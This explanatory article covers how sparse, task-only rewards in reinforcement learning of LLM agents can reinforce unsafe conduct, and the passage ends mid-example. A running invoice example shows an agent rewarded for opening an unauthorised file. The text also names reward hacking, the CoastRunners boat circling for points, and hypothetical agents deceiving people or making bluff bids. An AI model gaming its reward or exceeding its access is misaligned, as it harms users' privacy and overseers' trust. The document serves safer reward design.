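# Sparse and single-objective rewards in reinforcement learning: their limits for agent safety and the denser and multi-objective alternatives

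## Background: how a reward trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. Each score is a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers use this method to turn language models into agents, which are programs that search files, run code, fill in forms or send payments over many steps with little supervision. In the most common design, the agent receives one reward at the end of each task, based on whether the task succeeded.

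That design has two weaknesses. First, the reward comes too rarely. The agent receives a single number after forty steps, which does not show which steps helped and which did damage. Second, the reward measures too little, since an agent that finishes its task by breaching privacy scores the same as one that finishes without a breach. The weaknesses need separate fixes: scoring more often for the first, and measuring other things besides task success, such as safety, for the second.

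The choice of reward matters more than it did two years ago because reinforcement learning now takes up a much larger part of training. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the processor hours used for reinforcement learning with those used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, reinforcement learning used about 5% as many hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, it used more than 1.7 times as many. By Lambert's count, the largest developers train agents in roughly a million practice environments, each of which needs a way to produce a reward.

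### What a tool-using agent does

A language model on its own only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to other software and give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of permitted arguments. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting loop in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*. At each step, the model either calls a tool or finishes with an answer. If it calls a tool, the software runs the call and returns feedback, such as a document, a table or an error code. The call may also change the software's state. The model then chooses its next step based on everything so far.

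Suppose an office agent has to settle a supplier's invoice. Its tools let it search a mailbox, open files, look up purchase orders and send payments. The agent's model writes a line or two of reasoning and a search for the supplier's name, and the mail system returns three messages. One model output together with the environment's reply is called a *turn*. The model then reads the messages, opens an attachment, looks up the order, and continues until it declares the job done. The full record of the attempt, with the model's text, its tool calls and the replies, is called a *trajectory*.

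*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates the ordinary text in such a record, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from the tool actions, which fetch information from the environment or change it. Much of the safety problem for agents comes from tool actions, because a call that sends a payment takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a reader can disregard a bad sentence.

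The model being trained is called the *policy*, the general reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given what has happened so far. Because the model samples its actions from these probabilities, it can produce different trajectories from the same instruction, and the training method described below depends on that variety.

The *grader* is whatever produces the reward. For the invoice, it could be a rule that compares the payment ledger with the amount due. For programming tasks, it is usually a test suite. It can also be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict scores, or a *judge*, which is a language model instructed to read and score the trajectory. An *outcome reward* is computed from the final result alone, while a *process reward* is given for an intermediate step or turn. Zhang and colleagues write the general case as a task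 reward on completion, an optional smaller reward for progress at a given step, and zero otherwise. Many systems omit the progress reward. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents on long tasks, the environment returns a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole trajectory after the last turn.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

The oldest form of the update, a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, already contains the main idea, which is to raise the probability of actions that led to high reward and lower the probability of actions that led to low reward. Whether a reward is high depends on what the policy usually gets. A score of 0.6 is good on a task where the usual score is 0.2 and poor on one where it is 0.9. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the difference is called the *advantage*. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of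 the update, and its size sets the strength.

A trajectory contains both text written by the model and text returned by the environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) attaches the reward for each turn to the marker that ends the model's command, and masks the environment's text so that only tokens the model wrote contribute to the update. Without the mask, training would also push the model to imitate the environment's text.

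Methods differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for training chatbots on human preferences, gets it from a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objects that this network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token carries a score. The paper's replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. For a group of G trajectories with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of trajectory i is

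Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s, where s = √( Σ (rⱼ − r̄)² / (G − 1) ).

Here r̄ and s are the mean and sample standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token that the model wrote in trajectory i gets the same advantage Aᵢ, whether it belongs to a useful turn or a useless one.

The formula is usually published with "std" and no indication of whether the divisor is G or G − 1. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists the convention for the standard deviation among the things that affect the estimate. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) obtains ±0.7071 for a pair of answers that score 0 and 1, which comes from dividing by G − 1. Dividing by G would give ±1.

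With this formula, if all the trajectories in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning from reward. Otherwise, the rarer a result is within its group, the larger its advantage is in magnitude. In a group of 16, the size reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), eight successes would each have an advantage of about +0.97, while a single success would have +3.75 and each failure −0.25. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Some later variants omit this division to reduce the bias it introduces between easy and hard questions.

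The rest of GRPO is meant to keep training stable. It limits the gain from moving a token's probability far in a single update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *OR Else* observes that how the advantage is estimated and what form the update takes can be chosen separately. A designer can therefore change the reward and leave the rest of the method alone.

Outcome rewards became standard because checking outcomes is easy and takes few resources, and they worked very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or run code against prepared tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarding a model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these reasoning tasks, whether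 they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen them lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well with the grader without doing what the designers intended.

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) notes that most methods for training agents still rely heavily on sparse outcome rewards. For an agent, a single reward has to cover a much longer sequence than it does for a mathematics problem. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a hard mathematics solution at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more and an agent's trajectory at 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Determining how much each action contributed to the final result is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer.

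### When the reward arrives and what it measures

An agent receives a *sparse* reward at few points in a trajectory, often only at the end, and a *dense* reward at many. A *single-objective* reward measures one thing, usually task success. A *multi-objective* reward consists of several separately measured rewards, such as task success and safety, even if they are later combined into one number. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. The entries below use the invoice agent as their example.

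| | One objective: task success | Several objectives: task success and safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse: one score at the end** | A pass/fail test: did the right amount reach the supplier? | A safety checklist for the whole trajectory, next to the pass/fail test: did the agent open anything off limits, or send data outside the company? |
| **Dense: scores along the way** | A step-by-step task score: credit for finding the invoice, for matching it to the order, for entering the right amount | A safety score for every turn, next to the task score: was this particular tool call permitted? |

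The safety entries belong in the right-hand column because they are used with a task reward. A safety score used alone would be a single objective, and an agent could satisfy it by doing nothing.

A reward can become denser (further down the table) without covering more objectives (further right), and the reverse is also true. A step-by-step task score could give credit for the turn in which the agent found the supplier's bank details, whether or not it was allowed to open the file that contained them. A checklist filled in at the end can establish that a breach occurred, but if it reaches the policy as one number for the trajectory, the harmless turns receive the same penalty as the turn that caused the breach.

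Real systems do not always fit neatly into one cell, partly because a grader may examine more than it passes on. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes an agent-training system that scores some trajectories against rubrics (checklists of criteria) and then converts each result to 0 or 1, so the update uses none of the rubric's other detail. In the later training of R1, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but it assigned each general query to one dataset or the other and applied only the matching reward. The model was therefore trained on both objectives, although no single answer to those queries had to satisfy both.

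Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO has mostly been used with a single objective, typically accuracy. Developers who have several rewards usually add them up and apply the formula to the sum. Turning several rewards into one number is called *scalarisation*.

### Four attempts at one invoice

Suppose the training system gives the office agent the same invoice four times, and the policy produces four trajectories.

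In trajectory A, the agent finds the invoice, checks it against the purchase order and pays the right amount, opening only authorised files. In B, it also pays the right amount but opens an unauthorised file. In C, it opens only authorised files but fails to pay the right amount. In D, it opens the unauthorised file and also fails to pay the right amount.

The grader is a pass/fail test on the payment, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it. The squared distances add up to 1. Dividing that by 3, one less than the group size, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.577. Each advantage is the reward's difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.87 for the two passes and -0.87 for the two failures.

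| Trajectory | Task | Conduct | Task-only reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | safe | 1 | +0.87 |
| B | succeeds | unsafe | 1 | +0.87 |
| C | fails | safe | 0 | −0.87 |
| D | fails | unsafe | 0 | −0.87 |

The update reinforces B exactly as much as A. In B, the call that opened the file gets +0.87, the same as the payment. C stayed within its permissions throughout but gets −0.87 on every token, the same as D. Other conventions change the size of these numbers (±1 if the formula for s divides by G, ±0.5 with no division by s), but A and B tie under all of them, and only a reward that also measured conduct could separate them.

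The grader made no mistake here. It was right about the payment all four times.

The update raises the probability of opening the file in B and lowers it in D, with advantages of equal size, so to a first approximation the effects cancel and this group does not train the model to open the file. But suppose the file holds the supplier's bank details, which the agent would otherwise have to ask a colleague for, and that in the next group both trajectories that open it succeed and both that leave it alone fail. The rewards are again two ones and two zeros, but now each trajectory that opens the file has an advantage of +0.87 and each one that respects the limit has −0.87. The update reinforces the breach because it coincided with success, even though nobody chose to reward it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood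 Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring pressures of this general kind, which make some traits of a model more common during training.

The problem remains when the policy gets better at the task. Once the policy settles the invoice on all four attempts, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. If the policy still opens the file in two of those attempts, the task reward does nothing to discourage it.

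## Working out what an end-of-task reward teaches

How much an agent learns from an outcome reward depends on how often the current policy succeeds, how many trajectories go into a group, and how many turns share the final score. A designer can estimate all three before training starts. Three short calculations use these estimates to predict how much the agent will learn, and whether the reward will favor a harmful step over a careful one when the harmful step is quicker.

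### How often the policy reaches the reward

A policy can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task has T steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of success on the whole task is then p^T. With p = 0.95, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, a fifty-step task about 8%, and a hundred-step task 0.6%, or once in about 170 attempts. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, use the same formula to explain why a pass/fail reward helps so little on long chains of tool calls.

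The result is very sensitive to p. Increasing p from 0.95 to 0.97 raises the chance of completing the fifty-step task from 8% to 22%, so designers should measure p on the policy they will train.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives typical lengths for well-known benchmarks. The last column below applies the 95% figure to the survey's counts of decision points.

| Benchmark | Turns | Tokens | Decision points | All right at 95% each |
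|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 | 86–60% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 | 77–36% |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ | 20–100 | 36–0.6% |
| ALFWorld, WebShop (simulated household and shopping tasks) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 | 77–36% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 | 60–21% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ | 20–100+ | 36–0.6% or less |
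| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100+ | 8–0.6% or less |

The last column is a rough warning and will often be too pessimistic. AIME problems have about as many decision points as SWE-bench tasks, yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports 77.9% on them. If every step had to be right, that score would require each step to succeed between 98.8% and 99.8% of the time. The model probably reaches this score partly by correcting itself, since it learned during training to check its work and try other approaches within a single answer. Agents can also recover from some errors, for instance by rerunning a failed search, but they usually can't recall a payment sent to the wrong account. For an agent, T should therefore count the steps that have to be right the first time.

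### How many groups teach nothing

GRPO computes its update from differences in reward within a group of trajectories, so a group whose trajectories all score the same produces no update. If the policy succeeds on a task with probability q, the trajectories in a group of G all fail with probability (1 − q)^G and all succeed with probability q^G. At a 5% success rate, eight trajectories all fail about 66% of the time, and doubling the group to sixteen reduces that to 44%. At a 95% success rate, eight trajectories all succeed about 66% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the chance that all eight score the same is under 1%.

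The two calculations can be chained. The fifty-step task above, with its 8% success rate, leaves about 53% of groups of eight without an update, and the hundred-step task leaves 95%. Calculating this for each task is safer than using an average success rate. If half the tasks never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but about 72% of the groups produce no update.

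*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had this problem with groups in which every answer was correct. These became more common as its policy improved, so fewer groups in each batch contributed to the update. DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, draws extra questions and discards the uniform groups until the batch is full. Adding this as the last of several changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still treats groups that produce no update as a problem to work around.

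Resampling has a price. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many samples one task needs, on average, before it has produced at least one success and one failure:

E[N] = 1 / (q(1 − q)) − 1.

That comes to 3 samples at a 50% success rate, 20 at 5%, and about 169 for the hundred-step task, where each sample is a hundred turns long. *DAPO* found that the extra sampling does not necessarily slow training, because the few longest answers take up most of the generation time anyway. But *DAPO* trained on mathematics answers of at most 20,480 tokens, which need no live environment.

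Dynamic sampling can also affect safety, because it discards groups in which every trajectory succeeded, and the trajectories in those groups may differ only in conduct. Nothing is lost while the reward measures only task success. A designer who later adds a safety score should include that score in the filter, or the filter will keep discarding the most useful comparisons.

### One score for every turn

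Even when a group contains both successes and failures, each trajectory gets a single advantage, which applies to every turn. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. In one SWE-bench set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one bad call at turn 3 makes such a trajectory fail, the update also discourages the 63 correct turns. In a successful trajectory, a pointless or harmful turn gets full credit. Cheng and colleagues add that a score of zero does not distinguish an agent that chose the wrong tool at the start from one that mistyped a parameter in the last call.

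Over many trajectories these errors partly cancel, because sound turns appear more often in successes than in failures. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models how many trajectories this takes when each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. In this model, information about a step decays exponentially with the step's distance from the end, and beyond a certain distance the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially. In a worked example with 10,000 finished silicon wafers and a blurring factor of 0.85 per stage, end-of-line tests can assess only about the last 47 stages. By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of wafers adds about four stages.

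Trajectories that start from the same point tend to succeed or fail together, so larger groups help less than they would if outcomes were independent. Emadi shows that a correlation of ρ between outcomes caps the effective group size at 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a group of 64 is equivalent to at most ten independent trajectories.

This model fits errors like a clumsy search query, whose effect fades as the agent searches again, better than it fits errors like deleting a file. The deletion has a lasting effect, so the outcome may carry plenty of information about it, provided that the grader's test depends on the file.

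Zhang cites some direct evidence from RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on one reward per trajectory ended up repeating the same safe actions. Zhang treats this as a failure found in one set of experiments, not a general law. Zhang also cautions that no fixed multiplier links the length of a task to the noise in the update, because the noise depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together too.

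### The effect on careful and harmful steps

More data reduces the noise but does not change which behaviour is rewarded. Averaged over enough trajectories, the update makes an action more likely if it leads to success more often than the alternatives available at the same point. Harm does not affect that comparison unless it lowers the success rate.

This can work against caution, because a cautious route may take more steps and each step is another chance to fail. Suppose the invoice agent can finish in ten steps by taking the bank details from the unauthorised file, or in thirteen by asking a colleague and waiting for the reply. At the 95% success rate per step used in the first calculation, the breach succeeds 60% of the time and the permitted route 51%, so the reward favours the breach.

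Some precautions can increase the outcome reward. Checking the amount before paying adds a step but can prevent a failed payment, so training will favour it if it prevents more failures than it causes. Respecting the limits on a file protects the supplier's privacy, but the payment test does not measure privacy, so under that test the precaution has only drawbacks.

This pressure adds to the effect in the four invoice attempts, where harmful steps in successful attempts gained credit and careful steps in failed ones lost it. The pressure disappears once both routes always succeed, but by then the policy may have settled on the breach.

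A designer can look for this pressure in advance by sampling a few hundred trajectories from the current policy, marking those that contain the step in question, and comparing the success rates of trajectories with and without it. The comparison is reliable only under certain conditions.

### When the record does not settle the sign

Zhang proves that a record of the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden condition takes one of two values with equal probability. The action always matches it, the visible text is the same in both cases, and the reward is always 1.

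The invoice task can be made to fit. Suppose the training data comes from an experienced clerk who pays at once when a supplier's bank details are current, and phones first when they have changed. The clerk knows which case applies, but the log does not mention it. Every payment succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| Hidden condition | What the clerk did | Reward | The other action in world 1 | The other action in world 2 |
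|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details current | Paid at once | 1 | Phoning would have failed | Phoning would have succeeded |
| Details changed | Phoned first | 1 | Paying at once would have succeeded | Paying at once would have failed |

In world 1 (where, say, phoning a supplier with current details means missing the deadline), paying at once would always succeed and phoning would succeed half the time, so the effect of paying at once is +½. In world 2 the effect is −½, and phoning is the better habit. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can tell them apart, however much data it has.

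The example depends on the action being correlated with something missing from the log. This is a real danger with records of work by humans, or by another agent that had more information. The danger is smaller when the policy generates its own training data, because its only input is the recorded text and it chooses actions partly at random, which breaks the link with the hidden condition. With enough attempts from the same history, one could then in principle estimate the action's average effect, but in a task of sixty turns the same history hardly ever occurs twice.

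Restoring the environment's state avoids both difficulties. The designer saves the state just before the step, runs the original action, then restores the state and runs an alternative. If both branches use the same policy, grader and rules for randomness from then on, Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect. This effect is relative to that alternative and that way of continuing, so a different alternative can give a different answer.

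An agent's saved state has to include the mailbox, the ledger and anything else its tools can change. Feeding the same transcript back into the model does not restore any of these. In practice, training requires either a sandbox that supports checkpoints or relying on an estimate. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, only 10 included a mechanism aimed at information hidden from the agent, and 19 addressed the difficulty of replaying a step. Many of the others spread the final reward over the turns without a true replay.

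### The case for outcome rewards

Outcome rewards have nevertheless worked. *DeepSeek-R1* did not constrain how the model reasoned, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what it could discover. The model learned to check its own work without being rewarded for doing so. Training raised its AIME score, and taking the most common of several answers raised it further, to 86.7%.

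The calculations help to explain this success. If a question has a success rate of 15.6%, which was R1's starting accuracy on AIME, all sixteen answers would be wrong in only about 7% of groups. R1 also gave each answer in a single turn, with no outside environment. There is much less evidence about agents, because R1 could not use tools and DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, where it reports no large gain over its earlier model.

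*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason why outcome rewards suit mathematics. It analyses a model that learns to judge mathematical solutions when only its final verdict is rewarded. If the correctness of the steps nearly determines the correctness of the answer, the model's verdicts can be accurate only if its reasoning contains information about the steps. Unsafe conduct is often only loosely tied to the outcome, as in the invoice example, and in such cases the argument does not show that the model's reasoning must contain information about the conduct.

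*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the most general defence of end-of-task rewards. It proves that learning from only the total reward for each trajectory is statistically no harder than learning from a reward for every step, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H, the number of steps. The extra data required therefore grows at most as a power of H, not exponentially.

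Their method fits a model of the step rewards whose predictions add up to the recorded totals, then uses it to fill in the missing rewards. For any policy π, the error in its estimated value is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The coverage term C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the policy that collected the data did. The theorem is useful only if C is modest, so everything π does must appear reasonably often in the data.

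The proof that totals are enough relies on different trajectories passing through the same states. A model could overrate turn 3, underrate turn 40 and still get the sum right for one trajectory. But the same beginning can be followed by many different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in the total of another.

Long agent tasks usually do not meet this assumption. A language model's state is usually the whole transcript so far, so two trajectories that differ at turn 2 never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem in discussing preference training. If each token is added to the state, C essentially becomes the ratio for entire trajectories, which is usually considered "prohibitively large". If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of fifty actions, the ratio for that trajectory is about 117. If it is twice as likely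 each time, the ratio is about 10¹⁵. The data the bound requires grows in proportion to the ratio. Emadi also says the theorem does not cover long reasoning chains. An agent task could still meet the assumption if a compact state that recurs often, such as the current contents of a ledger, held everything relevant to the reward and the next action.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. The outcome of a pass/fail test that requires every step to be right is instead a product of the step results. A designer could write it as a sum by assigning the whole result to the last step, but that step's reward would then depend on the full history, and the coverage problem would return.

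Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, quantify the difference. When the outcome is a sum of step rewards, learning from totals alone multiplies the number of trajectories needed by roughly H, the number of steps, so a fifty-step task needs about fifty times as many. When every step must succeed, on some problems any method needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to come within 1/8 of the best policy's success rate. That is 256 trajectories for ten steps and about 280 trillion for fifty, even with good coverage of individual steps and a fully predictable environment. These problems are worst cases, in which almost no trajectory in the data is informative. A pretrained model usually starts from a much better position, as R1 did.

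Both of these papers deal with a fixed dataset, whereas agents normally collect new trajectories as they train. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome rewards are enough in that setting under a related coverage condition. In some two-step problems, however, learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards as the number of reward parameters grows.

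Even where the theorem of Jia and colleagues applies, the step rewards it recovers are shares of the recorded outcome. If that outcome is task success, opening the unauthorised file gets a reward equal to its contribution to that success, and the breach of privacy does not change that reward.

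## Working out what a single objective leaves out

To protect the supplier's privacy in the invoice task, a designer has to change what the reward measures. Critics of single-objective rewards often claim both that rewarding task success alone is dangerous and that no single number can express everything people want from an agent. These two problems have different remedies. If the danger comes only from leaving safety out, the designer can add a safety term to the existing reward. But if no single number is enough, the designer has to keep several scores separate and find a training method that can use them.

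### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton also co-authored, makes a bolder proposal. It suggests that intelligence and abilities such as perception, language and social skill arise because they help an agent to maximise reward. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, whereas this proposal is about the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing any one of those goals. The main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that sparse, single-objective reward,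 it learned new openings in Go and how to balance influence against territory. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can have several objectives, but argue that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised variant of the general problem. According to the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton said more bluntly after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

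Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single reward could produce some of these abilities, including learning and imitation. But they object that a weighted sum cannot reach some trade-offs between objectives and cannot give one objective strict priority over another. They also argue that the single-objective problem is the special case, not the general one, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

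Their other objection is that pursuing a single objective can be dangerous. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. A more everyday example is an agent that trades a household's solar power. It might earn more by submitting bluff bids, which its owner and the other households would find unacceptable.

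The pebble example supports the critics' argument more than that of Silver and colleagues. If almost any reward can produce a capable agent, an agent's capability is not evidence that its reward covers what people care about. An agent that learns to persuade people to collect pebbles could also learn to deceive them, and a reward that counts pebbles would not distinguish persuasion from deception.

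### What happens to the attributes a reward omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of the claim about danger. In their model, a human values L attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a *proxy*, a reward that depends on only J of them (J < L). The human always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes. All the attributes draw on a limited pool of resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot keeps optimising until the proxy reaches its maximum.

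The theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one, so the state could not have been final. The proof does not assume that the robot is hostile to the omitted attribute.

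The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The human cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6.4, and none can go below zero. Utility is then 18.8. A proxy that counts only revenue and quality leads the system to raise those two at the expense of the others. If it raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility peaks at 20 when all four reach 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and quality are about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

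In this example, the minimum of zero limits the damage. A second theorem shows when damage has no such limit. If, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition on these sets means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It fails if, for example, two attributes always trade off one for one and the human values them equally, because the robot could then exchange one for the other forever without doing harm.

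In the invoice task, the shared resource is the agent's effort. Asking a colleague for the bank details takes more steps than opening the unauthorised file, so privacy competes with the payment for effort, as the theorem assumes. Other omitted attributes may not compete. If a polite email takes no more effort than a rude one, the payment test favours neither. Training also usually stops well before the proxy reaches its maximum, and in the recommendation example early optimisation was beneficial. The theorem is therefore good evidence about where continued optimisation leads when attributes compete, but it does not predict how much harm a particular agent will do.

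OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its turns to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Finishing the race and hitting targets competed for the agent's time.

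The boat received its reward often. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that they changed which behaviour earned the most reward. A dense reward can therefore still leave out part of what the designer wants.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss does not occur if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and the proxy values the included attributes as the human does. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This is generally hard to arrange because nobody can list everything that should stay unchanged, but it can be easy for a known hazard. For example, a permission system that blocks access to the supplier's file protects its contents whatever the reward is.

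The human can also update the proxy as the world changes. This isn't guaranteed to help if the robot is wasteful, since it could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. But if the robot gives up omitted attributes only to gain included ones, the human can safely choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, let the robot make a small change, then reconsider. In the recommendation example, revenue and quality are the right attributes to include at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable at the margin, and the human should stop the system or change the proxy.

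A reward that includes every attribute can still fail if it measures or weights them badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses a traffic example in which the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters for carbon emissions. A proxy could include both but weight them wrongly, use a poor measure of the right concept, or measure the right thing over too small an area. The paper trains agents on nine faulty proxies and scores their behaviour with the true reward. Designers can run the same check whenever a fuller measure exists but is harder to obtain.

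### What one number cannot express

Suppose the designer now adds safety to the reward. Whether one number can represent both the task and safety depends on what information the reward can use. Most of the mathematical results are about *scalar Markovian* rewards, which are single numbers (scalar) that depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there (Markovian). The agent maximises the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted.

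A reward that depends only on the current state and action can fail to capture a common accounting control. Suppose an agent needs two approvals for a payment and can ask either Ana or Ben each time, but the same person must not approve twice. The recorded state shows only whether this is the first or second approval. To rank Ana then Ben above Ana twice, the reward for the second approval must be higher for Ben, but to rank Ben then Ana above Ben twice, it must be higher for Ana. No reward based on this state can do both, because the state doesn't show who gave the first approval.

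*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result behind this example. Its simplest case is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markovian reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others. The paper also tests 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward, so the failures are not limited to contrived cases.

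Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of task that matter for safety. They define a reward as expressing a task if it ranks all policies in the desired order. Just ranking the desired policy first would be much easier, and a Markovian reward can do that for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. But training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters too.

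"On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive ..." proves that, for tasks with several objectives, a single scalar Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on policies' average scores only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those scores. This rules out giving safety strict priority, judging a policy by its lowest average score on any objective, and counting how many thresholds it meets. It also rules out the natural safety instruction to reach a required average level of safety and then maximise task success. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the requirement.

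In risk-sensitive tasks, the spread of results matters as well as the average. A designer might prefer a policy that always scores 5 to one that scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. The usual way to express this preference is to transform the total score so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that no Markovian reward can reproduce such a transformation for all possible trajectories when each step's reward counts at least half as much as the one before. A Markovian reward can only rescale the total or add a constant to it.

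The third kind, modal tasks, depends on what the agent *could* do, whether or not it does it. The paper's example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". For an office agent, this could mean never deleting a file that it cannot restore. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express the instruction by penalising every state from which return is impossible. No single reward expresses it in all environments, because the states to penalise differ. A designer can work out those states for a training sandbox, but the resulting reward may be wrong elsewhere.

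### Three policies and a coin toss

An example shows what a weighted sum can miss and why averages can mislead. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) for task success and safety on every trajectory. The first always completes the task but unsafely, the second does modestly on both, and the third is safe but never completes the task.

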